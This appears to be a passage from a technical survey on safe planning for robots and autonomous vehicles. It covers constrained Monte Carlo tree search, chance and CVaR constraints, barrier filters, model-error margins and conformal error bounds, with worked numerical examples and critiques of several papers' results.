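This test can be stricter than a budget on average cost. Suppose an action has a 10% chance of leading to a state where the agent can't avoid a cost of 0.5. The expected cost is 0.05, which is within a budget of 0.1. But in that state the critic predicts 0.5, so the planner prunes every action there.

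If the networks disagree too much about an action's cost, C-MCTS ignores their prediction and leaves the action in the tree. The agent exceeded its budget when a strict limit on disagreement made C-MCTS ignore most predictions, but stayed within it when the limit was looser. A more cautious design would prune actions whose cost is unclear, but this could leave the agent with no actions to choose from.

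On Rocksample, which has discrete actions, C-MCTS earned more than CC-POMCP's method with about a thousandth of the simulations.

| Rocksample grid and rocks | Reward: CC-POMCP's method, about 1 million simulations | Reward: C-MCTS, about 1,000 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5, 7 rocks | 13.72 | 13.93 |
| 7 × 7, 8 rocks | 9.83 | 11.0 |
| 11 × 11, 11 rocks | 5.26 | 7.14 |

C-MCTS saves less computing time than the table suggests, and the saving may be hard to estimate. C-MCTS has to run its networks at every expansion, and the count leaves out offline training. Parthasarathy and colleagues did not compare running times because they wrote the two programs in different languages.

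Ordinary tree search was also tested with a fixed penalty, using the best multiplier worked out in advance. This favours scalarisation, because a designer would not normally know that multiplier. The fixed penalty earned more reward than CC-POMCP's method and kept the average cost close to the budget, but many individual runs exceeded it. C-MCTS earned at least as much reward with fewer runs over budget. Its cost estimates vary less between simulations, so it can stay near the limit while crossing it less often.

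### When the planner's model is wrong

The other planners in this section all estimate cost with the same model they plan with. If that model leaves out a danger, more simulations make the cost estimate more precise but don't correct it. C-MCTS instead estimates cost with a separate critic, which can learn from a more accurate simulator than the planner's.

Parthasarathy and colleagues tested this on an 8 by 8 grid where an agent must reach the top right corner without entering unsafe squares. It can go along the top or up the right-hand side. In the real environment, wind in eight squares at the top pushes the agent down with probability 0.3 at each step. The planner's model had no wind, while the simulator used to train the critic had wind with probability 0.25. The cost budget was 0, which again amounts to a pointwise constraint.

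CC-POMCP used both routes, because both are safe without wind, and it broke the constraint despite running about a million simulations per decision. C-MCTS used only the right-hand route and had no violations in 100 runs, with 512 simulations per decision. The critic's error about the wind did no harm here because, with a budget of 0, it only had to learn that the wind could push the agent into an unsafe square, which it could learn equally well from a wind probability of 0.25 or 0.3.

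With a larger budget, the size of the simulator's error starts to matter. In a Rocksample test with a budget of 1, Parthasarathy and colleagues trained the critic in a simulator that overstated the accuracy of the rover's sensor. The agent exceeded the budget when the accuracy was off by up to 32.5%, and behaved more safely when it was off by up to 11.7%. At the larger error, the critic had learned what the task costs with a better sensor than the rover had. The networks' disagreement offers little protection against this, since they all learned from the same simulator and can predict the same wrong cost.

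## How does tree search limit the probability and severity of failure?

The planners in the previous section limit average cost, so they do not distinguish between a scrape that costs 0.1 in every run and a crash that costs 100 in one run out of 1,000. An operator who would accept the scrape but not the crash can set a chance constraint, which limits how often runs fail, or a CVaR limit, which caps the average cost of the worst runs. Both are hard for a tree search to enforce because they depend on outcomes that it rarely simulates.

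### How risk adds up along a branch

If step $t$ of a branch has a failure probability of $p_t$ and the steps are independent, the probability of surviving $T$ steps is

$$(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\cdots(1-p_T).$$

With a risk of 0.1% per step, 1.5% of runs fail within 15 steps and 9.5% within 100.

A tree can compute the total from the leaves upwards. If $p$ is the risk of the next step and $F'$ the risk of everything after it, the total risk is

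$$F = p + (1-p)F'.$$

This is exact even for dependent steps, as long as $F'$ counts only the runs that survived the next step. Suppose an agent believes there is a 10% chance that it is already beyond a cliff edge, and it stands still for two steps. Its position doesn't change between steps, so the true risk is 10%. A planner that leaves the failed positions in the belief gets $p = F' = 0.1$ and a total of 19%. If it removes them first, $F'$ is 0 and the total is the correct 10%.

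### What 1,000 simulations can show

A failure with probability 0.001 occurs on average once in 1,000 simulations and has a 37% chance of not occurring at all. Tree search also divides its simulations among many actions. If a risky action gets 50 of the 1,000, the chance that none of them fails is 95%. The planner would need about 3,000 simulations of that action for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and about 100,000 to estimate the failure probability with a standard error of 10% of its value.

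Severity is no easier to estimate. Suppose the failure occurs in one run in 1,000 and has a cost of 100, while all other runs have a cost of 0. The average cost of the worst 1% of runs is then 10. In a batch of 1,000 simulations, the worst 1% is ten runs, so the estimate is 0 if the batch contains no failure (37% probability), 10 if it contains one (37%) and 20 or more if it contains more than one (26%).

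*Importance sampling* makes failures more common in the simulations. The planner might draw strong gusts more often than they really occur, then weight each run by its true probability divided by its probability in the simulation. If this raises the failure rate from 0.001 to 0.1 and each failed run gets a weight of 0.01, 1,000 runs contain about 100 failures. The standard error of the estimated failure rate falls from about 100% of the true value to just under 10%. But the designer has to know which disturbances cause failures, because sampling some disturbances more often can make failures with other causes rarer in the simulations.

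### Learning the probability of failure

A planner can also learn from failures in earlier runs. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network that takes a summary of the belief, such as its mean and standard deviation. The network outputs the expected reward, the probability of failing at some point from then on, and action probabilities that guide the search.

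Training alternates between two stages. The planner first carries out many runs with the current network and labels each step by whether the run failed at that step or later. The network then trains on these labels, along with the rewards and the actions that the search preferred.

The agent replans at every step of these runs, so the labels include the risks that later decisions add. The planner applies its failure limit separately to each decision, so small risks can add up to a much larger one over the run. A network trained on such runs can learn to predict this total risk.

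During the search, the network supplies $F'$ at the leaves, and the planner passes $p + w(1-p)F'$ up the tree and averages it for each action. A weight $w$ below 1 reduces the influence of later failures and so understates the risk of the whole run. Moss and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that immediate and later failures are independent, so it can also double-count, as in the cliff example.

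### A threshold that moves

The search chooses among actions whose estimated failure probability $F(b,a)$ is below a threshold. With a fixed threshold, there may be no such action. ConstrainedZero therefore gives each belief $b$ in the tree its own threshold $\Delta(b)$, which starts at the target $\delta$. After each visit, the planner updates it:

$$\Delta(b) \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\Delta(b) + \eta\,(e-\delta),\; \min_{a'} F(b,a'),\; \max_{a'} F(b,a')\big).$$

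Here $e$ is 1 if the latest estimate exceeded the threshold and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is a step size. Clipping keeps the threshold between the lowest and highest estimates at that belief. The search then uses the larger of $\Delta(b)$ and $\delta$, so the adjustment can only loosen the target.

The main experiments used a step size of 0.00001, so with a target of 1%, even 1,000 estimates in a row above the threshold would raise it by only about one percentage point. Clipping raises the threshold immediately so that the planner always has an action to choose. If the safest action tried so far has an estimated risk of 8%, the threshold rises to 8%, which allows that action but is eight times the target.

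The update comes from *adaptive conformal inference*, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021 for prediction intervals. It widens an interval after a miss and narrows it after a hit, so that the long-run share of misses approaches a target however the data were generated. In ConstrainedZero, a "miss" is an estimated risk above the threshold. The rule is therefore best understood as adjusting the threshold online to regulate how often estimates exceed it, which is different from how often the agent fails.

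Even that regulation is slow. Without clipping, the share of misses after $n$ updates is within about $1/(\eta n)$ of the target, so getting within one percentage point could take 10 million visits to the same belief. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that approximations in planning can make the share deviate from the target despite the convergence theory.

### What the network and the threshold contribute

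The first of three tests is a version of LightDark in which the agent moves one unit at a time and fails if it stops away from the origin. In the second, an aircraft changes its vertical speed to avoid another. The third is a version of the carbon-storage problem Spillpoint in which any leak is a failure. Each entry gives the failure rate and average reward over 100 runs.

| Version | LightDark (target 1%) | Collision avoidance (target 1%) | Carbon storage (target 5%) |
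|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1%; 13.07 | 0%; −0.74 | 5%; 2.62 |
| Fixed threshold | 66%; 27.47 | 3%; −1.00 | 69%; 6.18 |
| Search without the network | 1%; 1.86 | 32%; 0.00 | 100%; 6.87 |
| Network's preferred action, no search | 1%; 12.88 | 0%; −0.86 | 6%; 2.45 |
| Lowest predicted risk, one step ahead | 80%; 0.05 | 0%; −1.62 | 0%; 0.00 |

The fixed threshold is stricter than the moving one, but it led to many more failures. A likely reason is that the program multiplies the score of every forbidden action by zero. When all actions are forbidden, they all score zero, and the risk estimates no longer affect the choice. Lee and colleagues tested CC-POMCP against a simple rule that forbade every action over budget, and that rule had the same weakness.

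Most of the benefit came from training. The network's preferred action did almost as well as the full search, and the difference in reward was clearly larger than chance only in collision avoidance. On LightDark, Moss and colleagues also ran the same kind of search with fixed penalties between 10 and 1,000, but ConstrainedZero achieved a better combination of reward and safety.

A hundred runs are too few to confirm a target failure rate of 1%. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as high as 4.7% after one failure in 100 runs, and as high as 3% after none. About 300 runs without a failure are needed to show that the rate is below 1%.

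All three tests had discrete actions, and Moss and colleagues leave continuous ones to future work. The planner trains and searches in the same simulator, which they assume is correct. The theory concerns the threshold, so it does not bound the failure probability of a single decision or a whole run.

### Pruning unsafe actions while the tree grows

*Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2024) presents a method that needs no training and allows continuous states, actions and observations. The constraint applies to beliefs. In the main example, every belief the agent can reach within the horizon must assign a probability of at least $q$ to safe states. The constraint can also limit severity, for instance by bounding the CVaR of the robot's depth inside an obstacle.

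When a simulation reaches a belief that fails the check, the planner deletes the action that led there. It also removes that action's contribution from the values and visit counts further up the tree. Suppose 70 of 100 simulations of a first move continued safely and earned 5, while 30 continued unsafely and earned 20. The move's average falls from 9.5 to 5 once the planner prunes the unsafe continuation. A planner that keeps unsafe simulations in its averages would keep overrating the move until the search shifted away from them.

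The planner checks each action twice, first on the belief after the motion but before any sensor reading, then on the belief after each simulated reading. The first belief averages over all possible readings, including those that the tree has not sampled. Suppose the safety threshold $q$ is 0.95, and nine readings out of ten leave the robot 99.9% safe while the tenth leaves it 40% safe. A tree with three readings has a 73% chance of missing the bad one, but the belief before the reading puts the robot's safety at 93.9%, so the action fails the check. If the bad reading occurs once in 100 times, that figure rises to 99.3% and the action passes the first check. A tree with 14 readings then has an 87% chance of missing the bad one.

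Before extending a belief, the planner replaces the unsafe particles with copies of safe ones, because a robot that is still operating must have been safe so far. This prevents the double counting at the cliff. It also means that if every reachable belief passes the safety check, the probability of surviving $T$ steps is at least $q^T$. With $q = 0.95$ and 15 steps, this lower bound is only 46%. Guaranteeing 99% over the same 15 steps requires $q$ to be about 0.9993, and a belief made of 1,000 particles then fails the check if a single particle is unsafe.

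"Anytime" means that the search can stop at any moment and the tree will contain only actions that have passed every check so far, whereas dual ascent meets its constraint only in the limit. But an action that looks safe after ten simulations may be removed after 1,000, because the planner has sampled more of its outcomes. "Provably convergent" means that, for a version of the algorithm, the probability of an error above any given size falls exponentially to zero as the search grows. Neither property limits the probability that a half-second search will miss a danger.

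Zhitnikov and Indelman report that their planner chose much safer actions than the baseline even with very few simulations, and earned more reward. They note that the constraint stays feasible in the limit only if the initial belief and the noise are bounded.

They also criticise ConstrainedZero because its training data may differ from reality by an unknown amount. Their own tree has a similar problem, since it depends on motion and sensor models that the planner assumes are correct. The check covers one planning horizon, and replanning repeats it at the next step. A sensor reading that the tree never sampled can still leave the robot with a belief from which every action fails.

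### Limiting the cost of the worst runs

Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, limit the severity of failure directly. Their planner, CVaR-MCTS, estimates each action's CVaR from its simulations, penalizes it in the action's score and adjusts the penalty multiplier at every node by dual ascent. An extra term makes rarely tried actions look riskier.

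The main safety theorem assumes that the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1 and that the estimated CVaR is within the limit. Let $\alpha$ be the fraction of worst runs, as before, and $K$ the number of separate costs. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true CVaR then exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$, provided that each node has had at least

$$N = \frac{4}{\alpha^2\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}$$

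visits. For one cost, the worst 10% of runs, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, this is about 148,000 visits per node. For the worst 1%, it is almost 15 million. A search with 1,000 simulations is far below either number even at the root, and nodes deeper in the tree get only a fraction of the visits.

The proof also has problems. It averages cost over the steps of a run, so a tolerance of 0.1 allows 2 units of total cost in a 20-step run. It sets the number of sampled runs equal to the number of steps in the horizon, although the two are unrelated. It also treats the simulations as independent draws from one distribution, but a tree search changes its choices based on the results of earlier simulations. The proof therefore does not establish the claimed guarantee for an ordinary search.

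A second version, W-MCTS, adds a safety margin of $\varepsilon_0/(\alpha\sqrt{N})$ to the estimated CVaR after $N$ visits. With $\varepsilon_0 = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$ (the worst 10% of runs), the margin is 1 after 100 visits and 0.1 after 10,000. The margin can only cover sampling error, because it shrinks with more visits and more visits do not correct a wrong dynamics model. Zhang and colleagues, however, present it as protection against errors in that model. With $\varepsilon_0 = 1$, the corresponding theorem gives at most 73% confidence, however many simulations the planner runs.

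CVaR-MCTS and W-MCTS both did well in four simulated traffic scenarios, where the driver could change lanes, speed up, slow down or do nothing. On the highway, ordinary tree search had a reward of 0.41 and a CVaR of 0.70 over the worst 10% of runs, compared with 0.76 and 0.30 for CVaR-MCTS and 0.84 and 0.24 for W-MCTS.

It is unclear whether the planners met the limit of 4 units over 20 steps, or 0.2 per step. If the reported values are totals, ordinary search also met the limit on the highway. If they are averages per step, no planner met it in any scenario. Zhang and colleagues leave continuous actions to future work, and their theorems do not cover a whole run with replanning.

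CVaR is also awkward to compute step by step. Suppose half of all runs lead to a state that always costs 2, and the other half lead to a state that costs 10 in 20% of cases and 0 otherwise. The CVaR over the worst 10% of runs is 2 from the first state and 10 from the second, which averages 6. But 10% of all runs cost 10, so the CVaR of the whole plan is 10.

According to Santos and colleagues, only the *entropic risk measure* can be computed exactly by working backwards through the steps:

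$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta C}\big].$$

Tree search can limit the probability and severity of failure by minimising the entropic risk measure, which gives high total costs exponentially more weight. A larger $\beta$ makes the planner more cautious. The measure also bounds the probability of a high total cost. For example, if its value is 2 at $\beta = 1$, at most 0.7% of runs can have a total cost of 7 or more. More caution requires more simulations because the error bound for choosing among several actions grows exponentially with $\beta$. For costs between −1 and 1, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 5 multiplies one factor in the bound by about 3,000. The planner minimises the measure but doesn't enforce a limit on it, and its theory assumes discrete states and actions.

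### Separating safety from the search

Vahs, Verhagen and Tumova (2026), in *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability*, argue that a single tree search is unsuited to keeping a robot safe when it cannot fully observe its state. Avoiding danger requires quick reactions, while reaching a goal and finding out where the robot is require long plans. Longer planning steps let the search look further ahead but make it slower to react.

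In a *reach-avoid* problem, the robot must reach a goal with one given probability and stay out of an unsafe region with another. One approach divides the work among three controllers. The first steers the average of the belief towards the goal. The second changes that action as little as possible while reducing uncertainty, using a function learned by reinforcement learning. The third, a barrier filter, corrects the resulting action whenever it would be unsafe.

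The filter represents the belief by particles and moves each one according to the dynamics model. It ranks the particles by their lowest barrier value since the last measurement. With 1,000 particles and a permitted risk of 1%, it keeps the 991 safest. It then solves a quadratic program to find the action closest to the proposed one that satisfies the barrier condition for all 991. If the true state behaves like one more particle drawn from the same belief, it has at least a 99% chance of staying safe.

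This guarantee covers the continuous motion between two measurements if the quadratic program always has a solution. It may have none because random disturbances can push a particle arbitrarily close to the boundary, where the required action may exceed what the robot can do. Extending the guarantee to a whole run also requires assuming that a measurement never turns an acceptable belief into an unacceptable one. The probability of staying safe over $M$ intervals is then at least $(1-\delta)^M$, where $\delta$ is the risk permitted per interval.

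With five measurements per second and a 1% risk per interval, the bound for one minute is only 5%. To limit the risk over a whole run to $\delta_{\text{run}}$, the risk per interval should be

$$\delta = 1-(1-\delta_{\text{run}})^{1/M}.$$

The paper's formula, $1-\delta_{\text{run}}^{1/M}$, appears to be a misprint, because with a 1% limit on the risk per run it would guarantee safety in only 1% of runs. With the corrected formula, the same limit over the one-minute run allows a risk of about 0.003% per interval, and the filter needs about 30,000 particles to certify that risk.

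The filter can also block the movements the robot needs to locate itself. In the paper's version of LightDark, the robot gets its most accurate readings right at the edge of the unsafe region. If the robot stops making progress, the second controller picks a different information-gathering action. This got the robot unstuck in one of the tests, but Vahs and colleagues do not guarantee that it always will.

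In reported experiments, the method had better safety and task success than tree-search planners for constrained problems. It also ran in real time on a floating robot that locates itself by detecting impacts with walls. The filter chooses continuous actions, although the reinforcement learning used seven or nine discrete ones. The filter's guarantee assumes that the models of motion and sensing are correct and that the particles are independent samples from the true belief. The assumption about the particles is only approximately true when there are few of them.

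## How can a planner allow for errors in its model?

Most guarantees in the earlier sections assume a correct model, but a model learned from data is never exactly correct. Planning makes the model's errors more dangerous, because a planner looks for the plan with the best predicted outcome, and some predictions look good only because they are wrong.

### How a search finds the model's mistakes

Suppose a planner considers 1,000 shortcuts through a forbidden zone, and its model has a 1% chance of wrongly judging each one safe. About ten of them pass the check. If shortcuts score higher than the safe route, the planner picks one of those ten, and the vehicle carries out an unsafe plan even though the model judged about 99% of the shortcuts correctly. This becomes more likely as the planner searches more candidates. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one unsafe shortcut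 passes is 39% with 50 candidates and above 99.99% with 1,000.

Predicted rewards have a similar bias, the *optimiser's curse*. If $N$ plans are equally good and the errors in their scores are independent and Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest-scoring plan is overrated by about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$, which is $3.7\sigma$ for 1,000 plans and $4.3\sigma$ for 9,000.

In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined failures of CEM planners that evaluate 9,000 candidates in a learned world model and score each by its predicted distance from the goal. For every failed task, they scored a known solution the same way. In the block-pushing task Push-T, the known solution scored better than every candidate in 29 of 34 failures with one world model and 23 of 28 with another. In those cases, the search had missed a solution that the model would have ranked first.

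On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the known solution never beat the candidates. The score was sound when applied to real outcomes, ranking a success above a failure 94% of the time, but with predicted outcomes it did so only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. On 168 new Metaworld tasks, Jia and colleagues solved 127 by averaging the 30 most relevant demonstrations without using the model. They solved at most 87 when they used the model to choose among demonstrations. These tasks had no safety constraints, but a planner that checks constraints with the same predictions could make the same errors.

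In *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a planner trained inside a fixed world model learned grasps that missed a cube, because the model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed. Better search cannot correct this error, but retraining the model on the planner's failures raised success on the harder tasks from 83% to 89%, and from 67% to 85% with a second world model. A missed grasp does little harm, but collecting failures is a problem when each one breaks a safety constraint, as a later section discusses.

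Some model errors do not affect the ranking of plans. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) reports that 35% to 83% of the variance in its models' scoring errors came from error shared by every candidate in a given state, so removing that part would not change the planner's choice. Shared errors still matter for a safety constraint, because it compares a prediction with a fixed limit. If a model overestimates every clearance by 20 centimetres, the planner still ranks the plans correctly by clearance, but it accepts plans that pass up to 20 centimetres too close.

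### Noise averages out, but a wrong model does not

Model uncertainty comes from limited data, for example when a car has never braked on a wet road. More data could reduce it, but would not remove random disturbances such as gusts of wind, which differ from run to run.

Random and constant errors add up differently over a plan. If each step has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the total error after 25 steps has a standard deviation of 25 centimetres, because the errors partly cancel. If the model instead overestimates the braking by 5 centimetres in every step, the total error is 1.25 metres. A planner that treated this constant error as random and allowed two standard deviations would leave a margin of only half a metre.

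### How one-step errors compound

Errors can also grow because each prediction starts from the previous one. Suppose the model's one-step error is at most $\varepsilon$, and the model is *Lipschitz* with constant $L$, meaning that if two states are a distance $\delta$ apart, the same action leads to predicted states at most $L\delta$ apart. The error $e_t$ then satisfies $e_{t+1} \le L e_t + \varepsilon$. If the planner knows the starting state exactly,

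$$e_N \le \varepsilon\,\frac{L^N-1}{L-1},$$

or $N\varepsilon$ when $L = 1$. For a one-step error of 1 centimetre, the bound is as follows.

| Lipschitz constant | 10 steps | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.07 m | 0.09 m | 0.10 m |
| 1.0 | 0.10 m | 0.20 m | 0.40 m |
| 1.1 | 0.16 m | 0.57 m | 4.43 m |

This bound is a worst case, and real errors are often smaller. Still, *World Models*, a survey by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), lists compounding errors among the field's persistent challenges. The bound also requires an $\varepsilon$ that holds at every state the plan reaches, which can be far larger than the average error on test data.

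Replanning helps because each new plan starts from the observed state. But checking a backup plan may still require predicting 20 or 40 steps ahead. If that prediction is wrong, the error may become apparent only when the vehicle can no longer stop in time.

### Judging a plan by its worst prediction

One defence is to train several models and believe the most pessimistic. The robust cross-entropy method, from *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* (2020), trains $B$ neural networks on the same kind of data, each with 80% of the total. It used four networks for one type of robot and five for another. The planner simulates every action sequence in all of them and computes

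$$\hat R = \sum_t \gamma^t\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} r(s^b_{t+1}), \qquad \hat C = \sum_t \gamma_c^t\,\max_b\, c(s^b_{t+1}),$$

where $s^b_{t+1}$ is the state that model $b$ predicts and $c$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. Reward is averaged over the models, while a single model that predicts a violation is enough to count it. The method then selects its elites by safety first and reward second, much like constrained cross-entropy. The cost discount $\gamma_c$ is 0.4, so a violation at the next step outweighs violations at all later steps combined.

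The tests used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot drives to a series of goals while avoiding hazard zones and fragile vases. The robot was not given the dynamics or the constraint in advance. The table gives the number of violations during the first 10,000 training steps, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Robust CEM | CEM with penalties | Random search with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
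| Point robot, fewer obstacles | 16 | 184 | 169 |
| Point robot, more obstacles | 231 | 746 | 601 |
| Car, fewer obstacles | 7 | 104 | 139 |
| Car, more obstacles | 96 | 578 | 509 |

Robust CEM earned slightly less reward than the other two planners. On the easiest task, the planners converged in about 10,000 steps, while a method without a dynamics model needed about 4 million. That is about 400 times as many, although the paper reports a ratio of 40.

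The constraint allows no violations, but the robot still broke it hundreds of times on one task while learning. The comparison also provides little evidence about the worst-case rule, because the other two planners used the same group of models. The planners differed in how they searched, so much of the improvement may come from discarding unsafe samples instead of penalising them.

Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. If five models each have a 1% chance of misjudging an unsafe shortcut, and their errors are independent, all five misjudge it once in 10 billion cases. If they all learned from data with no wet roads, they may all make the same mistakes, like the critic networks in C-MCTS. About ten of the 1,000 shortcuts would then still pass. In robust CEM, a single classifier labels which predicted states are violations, so the worst-case rule does not protect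 against the classifier's errors.

The worst-case rule can also reject safe plans. If it uses five models, each with an independent 2% chance of a false alarm at each step, it rejects about 55% of safe eight-step plans.

Later work made the caution adjustable. *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adds a penalty for model uncertainty to the predicted cost, and adjusts the penalty based on the costs the agent actually incurs. *Back on Track* (2026) also restricts the planner to sampling actions near those of an existing policy, in directions that the training data support. This reduces but does not eliminate the exploitation of model errors, and it gives the planner fewer chances to find a good plan that nobody has tried.

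### Tightening a constraint by an error bound

If the planner has a bound on its prediction error, it can add that bound to every safety distance. A Gaussian process, the statistical model used earlier to choose promising actions, can supply the bound because it predicts both the next state and how uncertain that prediction is. The uncertainty grows with distance from the training data, so unfamiliar manoeuvres need larger margins.

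Suppose the predicted standard deviation is 1 centimetre per step and the planner allows for two standard deviations, so $\varepsilon$ is 2 centimetres. With $L = 1.1$, the error bound is 2 centimetres after one step, 12 after five and 32 after ten. If the vehicle must stay at least 50 centimetres from a wall, its predicted position must be at least 52 centimetres away at step one and 82 at step ten. The planner may therefore reject a corridor that the vehicle could use safely, because the corridor lies ten steps ahead.

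Tube MPC avoids most of this growth by adding a second controller that pulls the vehicle back towards its planned path. If that controller reduces $L$ to 0.8, the error can never exceed 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 centimetres, however long the plan is. The planner must also tighten its limits on steering and braking to leave this controller room to act.

A margin of two standard deviations covers about 95% of Gaussian errors in one step. Over ten steps, the chance that at least one error exceeds its margin could be as high as 50%. To cover the whole plan with 95% probability, the planner can require 99.5% coverage at each step, which takes 2.8 standard deviations and raises the margin at step ten from 32 to 45 centimetres.

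The accuracy of these figures depends on the Gaussian process. If it assumes that the dynamics vary smoothly, it can make wrong predictions with high confidence where dry road turns to ice. *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method* uses neural networks because Gaussian processes struggle with discontinuous dynamics and scale poorly to large data sets and many variables.

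### A margin that follows the observed error

A planner can also measure its model's error while it drives. Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Residual-Conservative Model Predictive Path Integral Control*, compare each new measurement with the state their model predicted one step earlier. The size of the difference, $s_k$, updates a running average:

$$\bar s_k = (1-\rho)\,\bar s_{k-1} + \rho\, s_k.$$

When $\bar s_k$ rises, Yoon and Kim's version of MPPI enlarges the obstacles and increases the penalty for entering them. It also samples actions closer to the current plan and raises the temperature $\beta$. The higher temperature spreads the weights more evenly over the samples, so a plan that looks best in an inaccurate model has less influence on the average. Yoon and Kim justify raising the temperature by proving that model error can shift the weights by at most an amount proportional to $\bar s_k/\beta$.

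The method was tested in simulation on a point mass and a two-jointed arm, with 50 matched trials for each. The point mass responded to commands with a lag of 0.9 seconds that the model left out. The arm's model had the wrong masses and left out a shorter lag.

| Measure | Point mass: MPPI | Point mass: adaptive | Arm: MPPI | Arm: adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 64% | 94% | 56% | 96% |
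| Steps in violation per trial | 4.16 | 0.62 | 3.08 | 0.10 |
| Steps to the goal | 233 | 249 | 101 | 26 |

The point mass took 7% longer to reach the goal than with standard MPPI, while the arm was safer and much faster. The experiment had no other baseline, so it does not show whether a fixed margin of a few centimetres would have done as well.

In their tests, Yoon and Kim increased the obstacle's radius by $\bar s_k$, up to 1 metre, instead of using the margin from the theorem. An average error of 0.01 therefore added 1 centimetre. The theorem's margin is the compounding bound divided by $\rho$. With 40 steps and $\rho = 0.2$, it is at least 200 times the average error even when $L$ is only 1. The same error would then require at least 2 extra metres, on a course where the goal was at 5 metres and the obstacle had a radius of 1.5 metres.

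The theorem also covers only the last state of the plan and assumes that the model's error does not grow during the horizon. That assumption fails when a car is about to move from tarmac onto ice, because the measured error is still small when the planner needs the larger margin. The claim that more model error always lowers the violation probability is also unproved. For a plan with a given clearance, one factor in the bound falls as the error grows, but another rises.

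A higher temperature also makes MPPI more likely to average two safe routes into one that hits the obstacle between them.

### Error bounds from held-out data

*Split conformal prediction* provides an error bound without assuming anything about the model or the shape of its errors. The designer sets aside some data that the model has not seen, and then:

1. Computes the model's error on each of the $N$ held-out cases.
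2. Sorts the errors from smallest to largest.
3. Takes the error at position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the bound, where $1-\alpha$ is the desired coverage.

With 1,000 calibration errors and 95% coverage, the bound is the 951st smallest error, because 1,001 × 0.95 = 950.95, which rounds up to 951. If the new case is like the others, its error is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,001 places in the order, so the chance that it is no larger than the 951st is at least 951/1,001, or just over 95%. A finite bound requires at least 19 calibration errors at 95% coverage and at least 99 at 99%.

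A planner needs an error bound that holds for a whole path, so *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) scores each predicted pedestrian path by its largest error at any step. A 95% bound $q$ on this score covers all steps of the path together, and the car keeps an extra distance $q$ from the predicted pedestrian at every step. The same ranking can bound the errors of a latent world model, which the next section covers.

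The 95% is an average over situations and over possible calibration sets. If one case in ten is at a junction, a bound could hold in 99% of cases on open road but only 59% at junctions, and still reach 95% overall. To be 95% confident that a particular set of 1,000 errors gives at least 90% coverage, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues would take the 939th smallest error instead of the 901st.

### The planner chooses its own test cases

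Split conformal prediction assumes that the new case and the calibration cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that all orderings are equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but the plans that an optimiser selects generally do not.

With a 95% bound, about 50 of 1,000 random plans have errors larger than the bound. If some of these are shortcuts whose danger the model underestimates, the planner prefers them, and the bound may fail for most of the plans it selects. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) point out that conformal bounds can be valid for any fixed policy but lose their guarantee once a designer uses them to choose the policy. Picking the boldest policy that still looks safe favours policies that happen to look safer in the data than they are.

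A designer could calibrate the error bound on the planner's own past choices, but the new bound changes what the planner chooses next and can also change how others behave. For example, a pedestrian who steps out in front of a slow car may wait for a fast one, so errors recorded at low speed do not represent those at high speed.

### What the corrections cost

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues handle this loop by changing the car's plan in stages. After each stage, they compute a new conformal bound $q$ from fresh runs and add an allowance for the effect of the next change. If $r$ is the old safety radius and $\kappa$ limits how strongly a change in radius can feed back into the pedestrian's behaviour, the new radius must satisfy

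$$r' \ge q + \kappa\,|r' - r|.$$

For example, with an old radius of 2 metres, a measured bound of 0.5 metres and $\kappa = 0.5$, the smallest valid radius is 1 metre. The car cannot reduce the radius straight to 0.5 metres, because the pedestrian might react to its bolder driving.

In the simulation, the target coverage was 90% and the predictor, by design, did not model the pedestrian's reactions to the car. The corrected radius settled near 0.78, compared with about 0.54 for a bound computed once and never corrected. With the required separation of 0.8 added, the car stayed 1.58 units from the pedestrian's predicted position instead of 1.34, or 18% further. The smaller radius gave a better route, but the share of runs in which the pedestrian stayed within it fell to nearly zero. Recalibrating without the allowance also failed early on but recovered once the radius stopped changing.

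The correction needs an initial radius known to be safe, new runs at each stage (1,000 in this test), and a limit on how strongly people react to the car. That limit is hard to justify for real pedestrians. The method also assumes that the car's own dynamics are known exactly.

A simpler correction allows for any change up to a stated size. If no event's probability differs by more than 3 percentage points between calibration and deployment, a bound with 98% coverage in calibration still has at least 95% coverage in deployment. With 1,000 calibration errors, the planner uses the 981st smallest as its bound instead of the 951st. If the difference may be 5 points or more, no finite bound guarantees 95%. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies robust conformal prediction to changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms, but a designer still has to estimate how large such changes can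 be.

Prinster and colleagues limit the change in the agent's behaviour instead. They start from a policy known to be safe and cap how much more likely the new policy may make any action. If the cap is 5 and the safe policy violates the constraint in 0.5% of decisions, the new policy does so in at most 2.5%, provided that the environment has not changed. Their method uses data from the safe policy to set the cap. It starts with a cautious value and raises it, stopping before the estimated risk exceeds the tolerance. An action that the safe policy never takes stays forbidden, however good it is. They tested the method on medical question answering, active learning and molecule design, so its value for continuous control is unclear.

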